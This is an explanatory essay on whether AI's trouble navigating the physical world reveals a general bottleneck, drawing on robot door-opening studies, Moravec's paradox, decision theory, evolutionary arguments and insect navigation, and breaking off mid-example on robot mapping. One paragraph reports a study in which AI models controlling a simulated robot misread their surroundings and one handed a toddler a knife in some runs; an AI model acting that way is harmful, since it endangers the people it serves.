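# Does the difficulty of navigating the real world reveal a general bottleneck for AI? The argument, and the evidence from chess and Go

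## What is the question, and how does a street differ from a chessboard?

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yet in 2026, robots still do not reliably open unfamiliar doors. Researchers disagree about what this contrast means.

Some think that acting in an open world, where nobody can list all the possible objects, events and rules in advance, draws on the whole cluster of capacities people call intelligence. They conclude from machines' trouble with streets and houses that AI as a whole is missing something. Others think the trouble comes from separate, understood problems in data, hardware and reliability, which engineers will solve through work and testing, without a new idea about intelligence. Chess is the usual example of the opposite of an open world, a closed domain with fixed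 rules, a known set of moves and a clear result.

Doors are a useful example because most people open them without thinking. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, a doctoral thesis (Calvert, 2026), uses them as its main test. The robot has to place its feet so that its arm can reach the handle and the door can still swing. It then has to open the door against a spring closer and keep its balance while the door pushes back. Calvert's robots opened doors 11, 12 and 32 times in a row after an operator had set up the behaviour for those doors. For a door in the laboratory's break room, the operator still had to adapt that behaviour by hand.

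A learning system shows the same drop more precisely. In *Video2DoorTraversal*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) filmed a door with a phone, built a simulated copy from the video and trained a wheel-legged robot in the simulation. On five real doors copied this way, the robot got through in 96.57% of 175 attempts. On three other doors of similar structure, with no further training, it got through in 80.95% of 105 attempts, and on the worst of them in 25 of 35. All of these were push doors. *MolmoB0T* (2026), which tested a robot on pull doors, reports less reliable grasping on doors with the handle on the right, and suggests this was because such doors were rare in the training data.

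Progress has still been quick. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Benjie Holson (2025) set robots a list of household challenges, with a bronze medal for getting through a round-knob push door and gold for a self-closing pull door with a lever handle. Holson expected the list to last for years, but Scientific American reports that a robot from the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 tasks within months. The company gives an average success rate of 52% across the tasks. So robots can get through doors, but they can't yet do it nearly every time at a door nobody prepared them for.

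The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests", and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He had early laboratory work in mind. His essay *The Universal Robot* (1991) recalls that in the 1970s reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. A similar gap exists within robotics. Fortune (2026) describes robot developers agreeing that a backflip is easier to program than climbing stairs, because a backflip mostly requires the robot to control its own body in free space. *Physical Learning for Robotics* (Posa, 2025) still ranks robots below a toddler in dexterity. Moravec's observation is separate from his explanation for it, which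 appealed to evolution.

### The board and the street, property by property

Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), sorts environments by whether they have five properties: the sensors give access to the complete state, the present state and the action determine what happens next, each decision leaves later ones unaffected, the world stays still while the agent thinks, and there are a limited number of distinct things to perceive and do. Chess without a clock has all of these except independent decisions, and taxi driving has none. *Environment types*, a lecture table from the National University of Singapore, adds the number of agents. Blair's *Tasks & Agent Types* (2018) adds whether the rules are known and whether the agent acts in a simulation or in the actual world. For the present question, it helps to add errors and scoring.

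| Property | Chessboard | Street |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can observe | Every piece, all the time | What the sensors reach; a parked van hides whatever is behind it |
| Rules | Known completely | Traffic law is known, the habits of other road users only roughly |
| Possible events | A fixed list of legal moves | No complete list |
| Others acting | One opponent | Many, each with a separate aim |
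| Time | The position waits | Traffic moves on during the decision |
| Errors | Cost a game, and the next game starts afresh | Can injure someone |
| Simulator | Exact | Approximate |
| Success | Win, draw or loss | Speed, safety, law and comfort together |

The table omits the need to think ahead because playing chess and navigating a street both require it. A careless move in chess can cause damage twenty moves later.

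Much of the technical literature centers on the problem in the row on observation, which is called partial observability. An agent faces it when its senses show only part of the state of its surroundings. Russell and Norvig give the example of a driver who is not looking in the mirror and so can't tell whether the next lane is empty, which the driver needs to know before changing lanes. The remedy is to keep an internal record and update it using knowledge of how the world changes by itself (an overtaking car will be closer than it was a moment ago) and how the driver's own actions change it.

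Partial observability is different from an open world. A poker player cannot see the opponent's cards, but can list every card they might be. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) reports that the program Libratus beat four professionals at one form of poker in January 2017, finishing $1.7 million ahead after 20 days, so hidden information alone did not stop machines. A street also hides things, but it is an open world because no one has a complete list of what they might be.

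The strongest game programs rely on a simulator both to learn and to choose moves. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, learned by playing against itself. *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (Stein, 2018) explains that the program knows exactly what the board will look like after each move and reply, so it can check where a move might lead before playing it. The roboticist Chelsea Finn told Quanta Magazine that such results had all come from "settings where you can perfectly simulate the world". Finn said a simulated robot arm can learn basic physics, but the simulation misses the details of touch that matter for screwing on a bottle cap. For a car, the gaps include bad weather, cyclists and the occasional bird flying at the camera.

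Success is harder to score on a street than on a chessboard. AlphaZero received minus one for a loss, zero for a draw and plus one for a win. A driverless car should deliver its passenger promptly to the right place, obey the law and give proper weight to human life when the situation is uncertain, and there is no agreed way to express all of that as a number.

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, groups several of these rows under one distinction, which goes back to the AI pioneer Herbert Simon. A well-structured problem has a definite starting state, a set of permitted moves and a test for whether a solution is right. An ill-structured problem lacks some or all of these, and part of the work is deciding what the problem is. Chess is well-structured, and it is also what Roitblat calls a formal problem, meaning that the physical pieces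 don't matter. Two computers can play an entire game without a board, but crossing a road always involves physical objects.

The contrast is less clear-cut than it looks in a table because, as Russell and Norvig point out, the answers depend on how one describes the task. Even taxi driving is discrete at a fine enough grain, since a digital camera produces a finite grid of pixel values, although no sensible program would plan at that level. A good description can also make a building more like a board by treating rooms and corridors as squares. Finding that description is part of solving the problem, and one of the disputes is whether machines can find it themselves.

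### The same contrast as a decision problem

The same four terms describe both a street and a chessboard. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. An action is something the agent can do, an observation is the information its sensors provide, and a reward is a number that measures how well things are going. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the standard definitions.

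A fully observed problem, or Markov decision process, consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, and two functions, T and R. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking that action there. The agent always knows which state it is in and needs a policy, a rule that picks an action for each state. The best policy maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Chess fits this form if one treats the opponent's reply as part of T.

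A partly observed problem adds a set of possible observations, Ω, and a function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The agent no longer sees the state, so it has to work from a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state given everything the agent has done and observed so far.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four squares. The goal is the third from the left, and the other three look identical. A robot that could be on any of those three gives each a probability of one third. It tries to step east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise moves it west, and it does not see the goal. The probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. It tries to step east again, still does not see the goal, and they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot is now probably against the east wall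 and should turn round. In problems of this kind, the best action may be one that only provides information, such as reading a sign, even though it brings the robot no closer to its destination.

According to *Belief-State Engine* (2026), solving such problems exactly is PSPACE-hard over a limited number of steps, which means computer scientists expect no efficient general method, and undecidable over an unlimited number, so no algorithm handles every case. These are worst-case results, and engineers have spent decades developing approximations that work on problems of useful size. The approximate solvers that *Belief-State Engine* surveys still require someone to supply the probabilities, or at least a simulator.

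That requirement limits how well the mathematics applies to a street. Both definitions start from a set of states fixed in advance, and Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model of the world. The theory is useful for a robot that does not know which corridor it is in, but much less so for one that meets an object its designers did not anticipate.

### Four things called navigation

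Navigation means moving through a place to reach a goal, which involves sensing, keeping track of one's position, choosing a route and responding to whatever happens along the way. Some navigation tasks are much harder than others.

Following a known route is the easiest kind of navigation. A warehouse cart that runs along a painted line has to stay on the line and stop if something blocks its way.

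A robot travelling to a point on a map must also work out where on the map it is. The office robot that Kaelbling and colleagues describe has a plan of the corridors, but it sometimes overshoots a turn or mistakes a T-junction for an L-junction. It may be nearly certain that it is in the north-east corner of a building but unsure whether it is on the fourth floor or the seventh. Engineers already had standard methods for tracking a robot's position when their paper appeared, but the common ones were better at representing one approximate position than a choice between two floors.

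Finding something in an unmapped place is a different job, because no one can compute a full route through rooms nobody has seen. Stein considers a robot in a university building whose goal is out of sight, about 100 metres away. A simple planner treats all unseen space as empty, so the robot goes into office after office and has to come out again. Stein, Christopher Bradley and Nicholas Roy instead treated each boundary between seen and unseen space as a possible move, trained a model to estimate the chance that the goal lay beyond it, and searched through sequences of such moves. Their simulated robot learned that offices are mostly dead ends and reached the goal much sooner. Stein acknowledges that this representation, which the researchers chose for this one task, would be useless for washing dishes.

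Navigating a street can be hard even with a perfect map, because the map doesn't show people or unexpected events. A driverless taxi may have a map of every kerb in the city, but it still has to predict what a cyclist will do while the cyclist is predicting what the taxi will do.

The dispute is about searching unmapped places and moving among people and unexpected events. Few would claim that a line-following cart needs general intelligence, so successes on fixed routes do little to settle it. Evidence from unfamiliar places is more relevant. For instance, in *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a humanoid robot, guided by OpenAI's general-purpose model Astra, that tidied a kitchen it had not seen before and fetched medicine that was out of view when someone asked for it.

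### Three senses of "bottleneck"

People who call the physical world a bottleneck for AI may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another.

The most modest claim is that robots lag behind software and will continue to until someone solves the problems of touch, balance and perception. It concerns only physical tasks, so it implies nothing about a program that writes code or proves theorems.

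A general bottleneck is a missing capacity that limits AI on most demanding tasks, including tasks very different from the one where it was first noticed. Roitblat argues that such a bottleneck exists. He says current models succeed because people first turn ill-structured problems into well-structured ones, and that a machine that depends on this help cannot have general intelligence. His argument does not rest on robots, and its main example of an ill-structured problem is climate change. Anyone who infers a general bottleneck from AI's difficulty with doors and streets has to show that the capacity missing there also limits AI on most other demanding tasks.

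The third sense is economic. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, observes that virtually all the visible progress in AI is in work that can take place inside a computer, while many forecasts of explosive growth assume robots that cook, carry and build more robots. If the robots come late, the growth those forecasts expect will come late too. The robots could be delayed for ordinary reasons, such as the price of a mechanical hand.

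A recent experiment shows how easily the different senses of "bottleneck" can be confused. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five of Anthropic's Claude models the same everyday situations twice, once as text and once with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but they often misread their surroundings when controlling the robot, and one brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so we can infer little about ordinary use from that rate. The gap between text and robot could reflect a purely physical bottleneck or a general weakness that text conceals. Telling these apart would take evidence on whether the same failure also limits the models in work without a body.

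An older name for a task that supposedly needs general intelligence is "AI-complete". Fanya Montalvo coined it by analogy with NP-complete, the mathematicians' term for a family of problems where an efficient method for any one would yield an efficient method for all. Mathematicians can prove that a problem is NP-complete, but calling a task AI-complete mostly expresses a belief that no narrower method will work. Such beliefs have a mixed record. Roitblat notes that Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would take general intelligence, but the programs that won did so by searching a tree of moves and replies. Machine translation was also once considered AI-complete, and language models now do it routinely. People still put driving and dealing with unexpected events in this category.

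## Why would moving through the world call for general intelligence?

The belief that driving is AI-complete comes from an argument that applies equally to houses, building sites and any other place a machine has not seen before. It has four premises:

1. Acting in unfamiliar, changing places takes perception, memory, planning, learning and common sense, all working together.
2. That cluster of abilities is what general intelligence consists of, or at least what it rests on.
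3. Machines still act in such places much worse than people do.
4. Success in closed domains such as chess does not supply the cluster.

The conclusion is that the difficulty marks a general bottleneck.

Premise 1 makes the cluster necessary for getting around, but other things are necessary too. A robot with excellent judgement and a bad hand would still fail to open the door. So a robot's failure shows that something is missing, which could be common sense or a touch sensor. Anyone who draws the conclusion assumes that a shortage of general ability explains the failures better than the alternatives do.

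The wording of premise 2 also matters. If general intelligence *consists of* the cluster, a machine with poor perception lacks general intelligence by definition, but it might still prove theorems well. If intelligence *rests on* the cluster, so that abstract thought works only when it is built on seeing and moving, then a machine that struggles to navigate streets should be expected to struggle with nearly everything else. The conclusion depends on this second version, which is supported mainly by evidence from evolution.

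### Moravec's case from animals

Hans Moravec made the evolutionary case in an appendix to his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980). He observed that, with few exceptions, the only natural systems with abilities like those AI researchers want are large animals that move. Neither plants nor animals that stay in one place have image-forming eyes or complex nervous systems.

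Moravec counted three separate instances of mobile animals developing good eyes and intelligence. In the line leading to mammals, eyes and a moderate brain appeared together in swimming ancestors about 450 million years ago, and brains grew sharply when the more mobile mammals arrived. The second instance is birds, which developed in parallel from reptile ancestors. When experimenters switch which response earns a reward, most animals take longer to learn the new rule than the original, but primates and virtually all birds catch on after the first switch. The third instance is the cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid. Most other molluscs are slow, nearly blind shellfish, while cephalopods have speed, good eyes and large brains. The last common ancestor of cephalopods and humans was a worm-like creature with a few neurons.

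The argument is stronger because intelligence evolved more than once, in separate lineages. If it had appeared only once, its link with movement could be an accident of one lineage's history. But some of the evidence was thin. Moravec's evidence that octopuses solve problems was a Jacques Cousteau film in which one pulls the cork out of a fishbowl to get at a lobster.

He attributed the pattern to variety. A creature fixed to one spot meets much the same conditions every day, so a specialised response can be best, but a creature that moves around keeps meeting new situations, which "places a great premium on general techniques". In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984) added danger to the explanation, since a wrong move can take a free-moving creature over a cliff.

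Moravec saw the same pressure in robotics laboratories. An arm on an assembly line handles nearly identical parts all day, so its makers do best with a gripper, sensors and a vision system designed for that one job. A rover meets clutter, rough ground and objects nobody chose for it. Moravec's own rover, the Stanford Cart, found its way using one television camera. Earlier vision methods for coloured blocks on a tabletop were useless in ordinary rooms, so he built a more general one that mapped obstacles in three dimensions from many overlapping pictures. *The Stanford Cart and the CMU Rover* (1990) reports that with this method the Cart paused for 10 to 15 minutes per metre and took about five hours to finish a 20-metre course.

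The Cart supports the claim about variety, but it also shows that a "general technique" can be modest. Its program coped with many kinds of clutter without recognising any objects, because it only had to register that something was in the way. The program was more general than one for coloured blocks, but still very far from general intelligence.

*Robots That Rove* gives better evidence for premise 4, that success in closed domains does not supply the cluster. The early programs that struggled to pick up blocks were larger than the ones that had already played games and proved theorems nearly as well as people, and they ran on more powerful computers.

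### One missed door

An imaginary errand in *Robots That Rove* illustrates premise 1. Moravec asks Uranus, one of his group's robots at Carnegie Mellon University, to go down the hall to the third door, go in, find a cup and bring it back. The program follows the wall, counts doors and enters the third.

The door recogniser detects the first door, and the count goes to one. It misses the second door, which is poorly lit and has garish posters on it. The wall-following routine works as it should, so the robot, Uranus, rolls on with its count one short. It recognises the third door, the one Moravec asked for, but counts it as the second and passes by. It then recognises the fourth door, which is open, counts it as the third and turns to go through. That door leads to a stairwell, and Uranus can't use stairs.

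Only one routine made a mistake. Every later step was correct given the count, and nothing in the program checked the count against anything else.

A separate routine called Detect-Cliff saves the robot. It continuously estimates the probability of a drop from camera data about the ground and from sonar and infrared readings. As that probability rises, a companion routine, Deal-with-Cliff, gains priority. Once its priority exceeds that of the cup-fetching program, it takes control, slows the robot, takes measurements more often and backs away. The programming languages used for robot arms ran instructions in a fixed order. Moravec's group found them inadequate for a rover, which must be able to interrupt its current task when something unexpected happens.

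Uranus is undamaged but doesn't get the cup. To get it, Uranus would have to infer from the stairs that it had miscounted, work out that it had probably missed a door in the dark stretch, and go back to look. This requires perception, memory, planning and some common sense about buildings, in line with premise 1.

A floor plan would probably have been enough for the robot in this corridor. With a map and a running estimate of its position, like the belief state that Kaelbling and colleagues described, missing one door would hardly matter. It is harder to argue that a map would be enough for surprises that nobody foresaw. Detect-Cliff works because its programmer knew in advance that buildings have stairs.

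Small error rates also compound over long chains of steps. A typical Cart journey took about twenty moves, and each had to be accurate for the journey to succeed. If every move had an independent 95% chance of succeeding, the whole journey would succeed only 36% of the time, because 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. At 99% per move, it would succeed 82% of the time. A machine can therefore be bad at the task even though it is good at every step, and in that case more reliable parts would fix the problem without any new idea about intelligence.

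Moravec drew a milder conclusion than the numbered argument does. He thought the surest approach was to build up from moving and seeing, since evolution had shown that a path of small steps exists. But he also thought that researchers who started with reasoning might succeed, by extending their narrow problem solvers to learning, common sense and perception as computers became more powerful. He wrote that the two efforts would most likely meet in the middle. On this view, mobility is a good route to general intelligence but may not be the only one. He also blamed AI's slow progress mainly on a shortage of computing power, which is an engineering problem.

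### Brooks's version

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made a stronger claim in a series of papers between 1987 and 1991. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) based it on the timing of evolution. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish and vertebrates 550 million years ago, mammals 250 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. Brooks inferred that language, expert knowledge and reason, which AI researchers had tackled first, must be "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". He defined this essence as the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce.

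Brooks recognized that the same evolutionary timeline could support the opposite conclusion. If symbols were the key invention, and everything sped up once animals had them, AI researchers could skip the slow early stages and work with symbols directly. He answered that mobile robots built around symbols performed worse than robots built up from sensing and acting, because symbols will not match a robot's sensors and motors unless someone has carefully connected the two.

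That answer relies on what mobile robots could do in 1990, which was mostly to wander, avoid obstacles and follow things. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, doubted that copying such insect-like behaviour would lead to higher thought. Kirsh pointed to concepts such as "red", which let a creature recognise that apples and paint can both be red and wonder what else might be. People also use concepts often and quickly. A person composing a sentence chooses among dozens of words within hundreds of milliseconds. Etzioni went further in *Intelligence without Robots* and denied that AI research needed robots as its foundation.

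Brooks supports premise 2 of the numbered argument, that intelligence rests on moving and sensing. But his robots got around without a detailed internal model of the world or step-by-step planning, and he concluded that most activity needs neither. If he is right, premise 1 is too strong, because a machine can do at least some navigation without the whole cluster.

### How good is the evolutionary evidence?

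The best-known objection to arguing from animals to machines is older than Moravec's thesis. In a May 1976 essay, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec noted that intelligence had evolved separately in vertebrates and molluscs and suggested that it "need not be so difficult to construct". John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, replied later that month in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution".

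Evolution can only modify creatures that already work, and each modification has to leave something that survives, whereas engineers can start from scratch. The fact that intelligent animals had mobile ancestors is therefore much better evidence about the routes open to evolution than about those open to engineers. Brooks similarly warned in *Intelligence without reason* (1991) that evolved solutions might be "terribly suboptimal" and that copying them could be a distraction.

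McCarthy was responding to a different argument, that machines should use neural nets because animals have them. He took Moravec to be making it, but conceded that he might have misread the essay. His example turned out to be a poor one, since biology provided a good hint in that case and artificial neural networks became the basis of most modern AI. His logic still holds, and one of Moravec's own comparisons illustrates it. Birds proved that flight was possible, and aircraft then surpassed them without flapping.

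McCarthy also doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the computing power. But he thought existing computers could reach it if someone programmed them well enough. So he too believed in something like a general bottleneck, which he thought was a shortage of ideas. He did not suggest that those ideas had to come from robotics.

Brooks's argument is also weak because elapsed time is a poor measure of difficulty. McCarthy had already observed that evolution seemed to have remained mostly at the lower levels, perhaps at a stage before sex. Brooks's own dates support this. About 84% of the time between the first cells and the present had passed before the first vertebrates appeared, and for most of that period no animals were navigating at all. If time measured difficulty, the hardest step in the history of life would be some improvement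 to the cell, which robots don't need. Natural selection also wasn't directed towards reason, which may have come late because few animals had a use for it.

Primates pose another problem for the mobility thesis. They all move, yet their brain sizes vary almost a thousandfold (*Why big brains?*, 2021), so something other than mobility has to explain the differences. The main rival explanation is social life. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) pooled 44 published analyses and found that sociality correlates with the absolute size of the brain and of its outer layer, the neocortex, while diet correlates with brain size relative to the body.

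Other researchers reach different conclusions. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* (2025) cites a meta-analysis by Powell and colleagues in which brain size was associated with diet, the hours an animal is active and home range size, but not with group size. The link with home range gives Moravec's argument some support, because an animal with a larger range has more places to remember. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. These results are too mixed to establish that the need to get around made primate brains large.

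A more basic doubt is that the demands of movement could produce good navigators that are not especially clever at anything else. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) gave a social task and a nonsocial task to 96 lemurs from six species. Species that live in larger groups did better on the social task but not on the nonsocial one. So the demands of a way of life can go with skill at meeting those demands without any broader ability.

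### Three lineages with complex brains

The closest thing to a systematic test of Moravec's thesis is *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition* (Coombs and Trestman, 2024). It records which of 35 traits occur in 17 groups of animals, starting from the premise that only three groups have complex brains and cognition: vertebrates, cephalopods, and euarthropods, which include insects and spiders. Moravec counted mammals and birds separately, but here they count once, as vertebrates.

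The three groups are the only ones with all six of these traits: sharp eyesight, layered brain regions for processing images, movable eyes, a sense of rotation in three dimensions, flexible limbs and the ability to travel at a metre per second or more. All six help an animal see while it moves and use what it sees to control its movements.

Part of this fits Moravec's argument well. Bristleworms include a sedentary group and a highly mobile one, and the mobile hunters have most of the advanced traits found in their phylum. But movement alone is not enough to produce a complex brain, because Coombs and Trestman also found animals that move without one. Box jellyfish swim fast by jet propulsion and have simple image-forming eyes, but no brain. Brittle stars, relatives of the starfish, row themselves along on flexible arms and also have no brain.

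The explanation also differs from Moravec's. He thought a varied world made general methods useful. Coombs and Trestman think the amount of processing a brain has to do depends less on how complicated its surroundings are than on its sense organs and the body parts it has to move. They cite an estimate that sharp eyes need about a thousand times as much processing as blurry ones.

Their account of planning compares the distance at which an animal can detect an obstacle (SD) with the distance it needs to stop (MD). If SD < MD, the animal collides. If SD = MD, it can just react in time. It has room to choose a way around only if SD > MD, and sharp eyes make SD large for a fast animal. On this account, looking ahead began as a way to avoid hitting things, which is some support for the idea that thinking depends on moving and seeing.

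The study is limited as a test because it covers only three lineages. All six traits occur in each of them, so it cannot show which traits led to complex cognition. Coombs and Trestman also left out any trait that one of the three lacked, such as colour vision, so their method could not have discovered that each lineage developed complex cognition in its own way. Some researchers who commented on the article called its criteria human-centred or thought it overrated vision, and two wrote that the causal link between sensorimotor systems and complex cognition "remains elusive". In their reply, *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition* (2025), Coombs and Trestman defended the emphasis on vision but conceded that their categories of learning were too broad and that researchers have hardly studied cognition in many of the other groups.

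The larger difficulty for premise 2 is that honeybees and jumping spiders have the six traits, as octopuses and people do. The traits may explain how complex brains became possible, but they don't explain what separates a bee from a person. Bees are also excellent navigators, yet few people would say they have general intelligence.

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, link body and mind more closely still, treating sensing and moving as part of cognition. They doubt that any line in the brain separates seeing from thinking. Some visual areas of the human cortex also take part in working memory and in handling numbers. Although this seems to support premise 2 strongly, Barton and Barrett also reject the idea that distant lineages converged on one general intelligence. In their view, animals with very different bodies should have correspondingly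 different minds. A robot that struggles in a kitchen might then lack skills tied to a particular kind of body, and a program without a body might not need those skills.

### Is the pattern real?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, questions the observation that started the discussion. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, points out that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the results. The trouble is deciding which tasks belong in the sample. Narayanan sorts them into a grid:

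| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices, picking hit songs |

Programmers routinely solve tasks in the top-left box and don't treat them as remarkable. Serious researchers mostly avoid the bottom-right box because they make no progress there. The other two boxes get the attention, with tasks such as soccer and web search. Soccer is a good test of progress because people show that it can be done, and web search is useful enough for companies to keep improving it.

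Suppose each box holds 100 tasks. A task's difficulty for people then doesn't predict its difficulty for AI. But if we ignore the top-left and bottom-right boxes, every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for AI, and vice versa. This perfect pattern comes entirely from the choice of tasks. A list of striking examples is therefore no evidence for a general law, though the paradox could still be true, since nobody knows how many tasks each box really holds.

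Narayanan also distrusts the evolutionary explanation for the paradox. When Moravec called reasoning easy for machines, he had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which planned how an early robot named Shakey would push blocks around. Narayanan replies that such programs worked only in narrow domains with completely specified rules. He speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill, and that nothing could learn it without the older abilities that underlie it. This speculation undermines the paradox, which treats reasoning as the easy part, but it helps the argument for a general bottleneck because it nearly restates premise 2. It can be checked by seeing how well machines without bodies can reason.

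Narayanan's objection does not undermine premise 3, because that premise does not depend on the paradox. It concerns one family of tasks, and researchers can measure performance on those tasks directly, as they have done with robots and doors. The robots' failures in such tests are not caused by a biased choice of examples. The objection does undermine the inference from the fact that AI handled chess early and doors late to a rule that whatever evolved first will be hardest to build.

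Computer vision is a good reason to distrust that rule. Sight is a very old animal ability, and people used to cite computer vision as a standard example of Moravec's paradox, until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012 and 2013. The improvement came from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. According to Narayanan, the scientific ideas behind it were largely in place in the 1980s, before Moravec published the book that made the paradox famous, but suitable processors were not yet available. Narayanan thinks robotics could change just as suddenly, and he calls it "false comfort" to assume that its difficulty will protect anyone's job.

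## Can an animal or a robot navigate without general intelligence?

Premise 1 is that acting in unfamiliar places requires the whole cluster of abilities, including common sense. Desert ants are a good test of this premise because they navigate extremely well, yet few people would credit them with common sense. According to *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*, ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* forage up to 1,200 metres across featureless salt flats and return to the nest by a direct route.

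### How an ant gets home

The ant keeps track of how far and in which direction it has gone, so it can head straight back to the nest at any moment. Biologists call this path integration. The ant gets its heading mainly from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky, and it measures distance with a kind of step counter. Desert ants loaded with food still measure the way home correctly, so *Walking on inclines* rules out, for these ants, an earlier suggestion that insects judge distance by the energy they use.

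Suppose an ant leaves its nest and walks 30 metres north, then 40 metres in a direction 30° north of east, then 20 metres south. The middle leg takes it 40 × cos 30° ≈ 34.6 metres east and 40 × sin 30° = 20 metres north. In total it has gone 34.6 metres east and 30 + 20 − 20 = 30 metres north. The nest is therefore √(34.6² + 30²) ≈ 45.8 metres away, about 41° south of west. To return directly instead of retracing its 90-metre path, the ant only has to remember its total distances east and north.

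The ant also keeps the reverse of this line, from the nest to the food, in long-term memory. In *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (2024), Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues tested whether ants could use two such memories to take a shortcut. They trained ants to walk through bare metal channels to feeder A, 4.5 metres from the nest, and to feeder B, 5.7 metres from the nest and 45° to one side. This put B about 4.1 metres from A, almost directly to the side. Then they removed the feeders and opened a new channel that crossed A and led towards B in one direction and away from it in the other. Of 60 ants, 40 first turned back on B's side of the channel, and their searches spread towards B. Of the ants that knew only feeder A, eight went one way and nine the other.

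Biologists have often treated a new shortcut as proof that an animal has a mental map. Voegeli and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, in which the ant recalls its stored line from the nest to B and walks until its running total matches that line. It doesn't need to work out where B is relative to A.

The method fails if an experimenter carries a homing ant from the feeder straight to the nest entrance. The ant doesn't go in, even with the smell of the nest around it and nestmates rushing in and out. It hurries off in the direction it would have walked from the feeder. Its running total returns to zero only once it is inside the nest.

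Errors also build up on longer trips, as *A simple mathematical model using centred loops and random perturbations* notes. An ant whose heading was off by 5° on a 100-metre return would miss the nest, often a small hole in the ground, by almost 9 metres. Ants therefore also use landmarks where there are any. They store views of their surroundings and head in the direction where the current view best matches a stored one, which can bring them home even from nearby places they have never visited. But this knowledge can be tied to a particular route. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* describes ants that had learned one route out and a different route back. When experimenters put a homing ant on its outbound route, it got lost.

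Bees may know more about the landscape. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes experiments in which researchers caught bees leaving a feeder, moved them in a dark box and tracked them by radar. The bees first flew the course that would have taken them home from the feeder. When that failed, they searched for a while, then flew several hundred metres straight to the hive, or to the feeder and then the hive, from places where they could see neither. Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, argues that bees remember a connected network of places. Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, built an artificial neural network that navigates using path integration and separate landmark memories, without an overall map.

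The dispute matters less for premise 1 than it might seem, because any map a bee has would have to fit in its small brain. A worker honeybee has about 810,000 neurons, according to *Arthropod spatial cognition*, and more than half of them process visual information. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons.

Engineers have built a drone that navigates in a similar way. In *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*, Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues (2026) had a small drone make a short flight around its home, taking all-round pictures and using path integration to label each with the direction and distance home. A small neural network learned to predict the label from the picture. The drone could then fly far away, return by path integration and use the network to correct its course on the last stretch. With a network of 3.4 kilobytes, it got within half a metre of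 home on every flight of 30 to 110 metres. With 42 kilobytes, it did so on 70% of flights of 200 to 600 metres in windy conditions, at an open site where the researchers had set out objects as landmarks. Navigation with a detailed map still requires a high-end laptop or comparable onboard computer.

### How a robot makes a map and plans a path

The ant and the drone mostly have to get back to one place. A robot that has to reach many places usually needs a map, and often has to make it itself. This is difficult because the robot needs to know its position to add things to the map, but needs the map to work out its position. Engineers solve both problems together with a method called simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM.

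Suppose a robot is in a straight corridor. Its range sensor measures a door 10 metres ahead, with a typical error of 0.25 metres. The robot drives forward until its wheels have turned enough to cover 6 metres, but wheels slip, so this distance has a typical error of 0.5 metres. The door should now be 4 metres away, but the sensor measures 4.6 metres.

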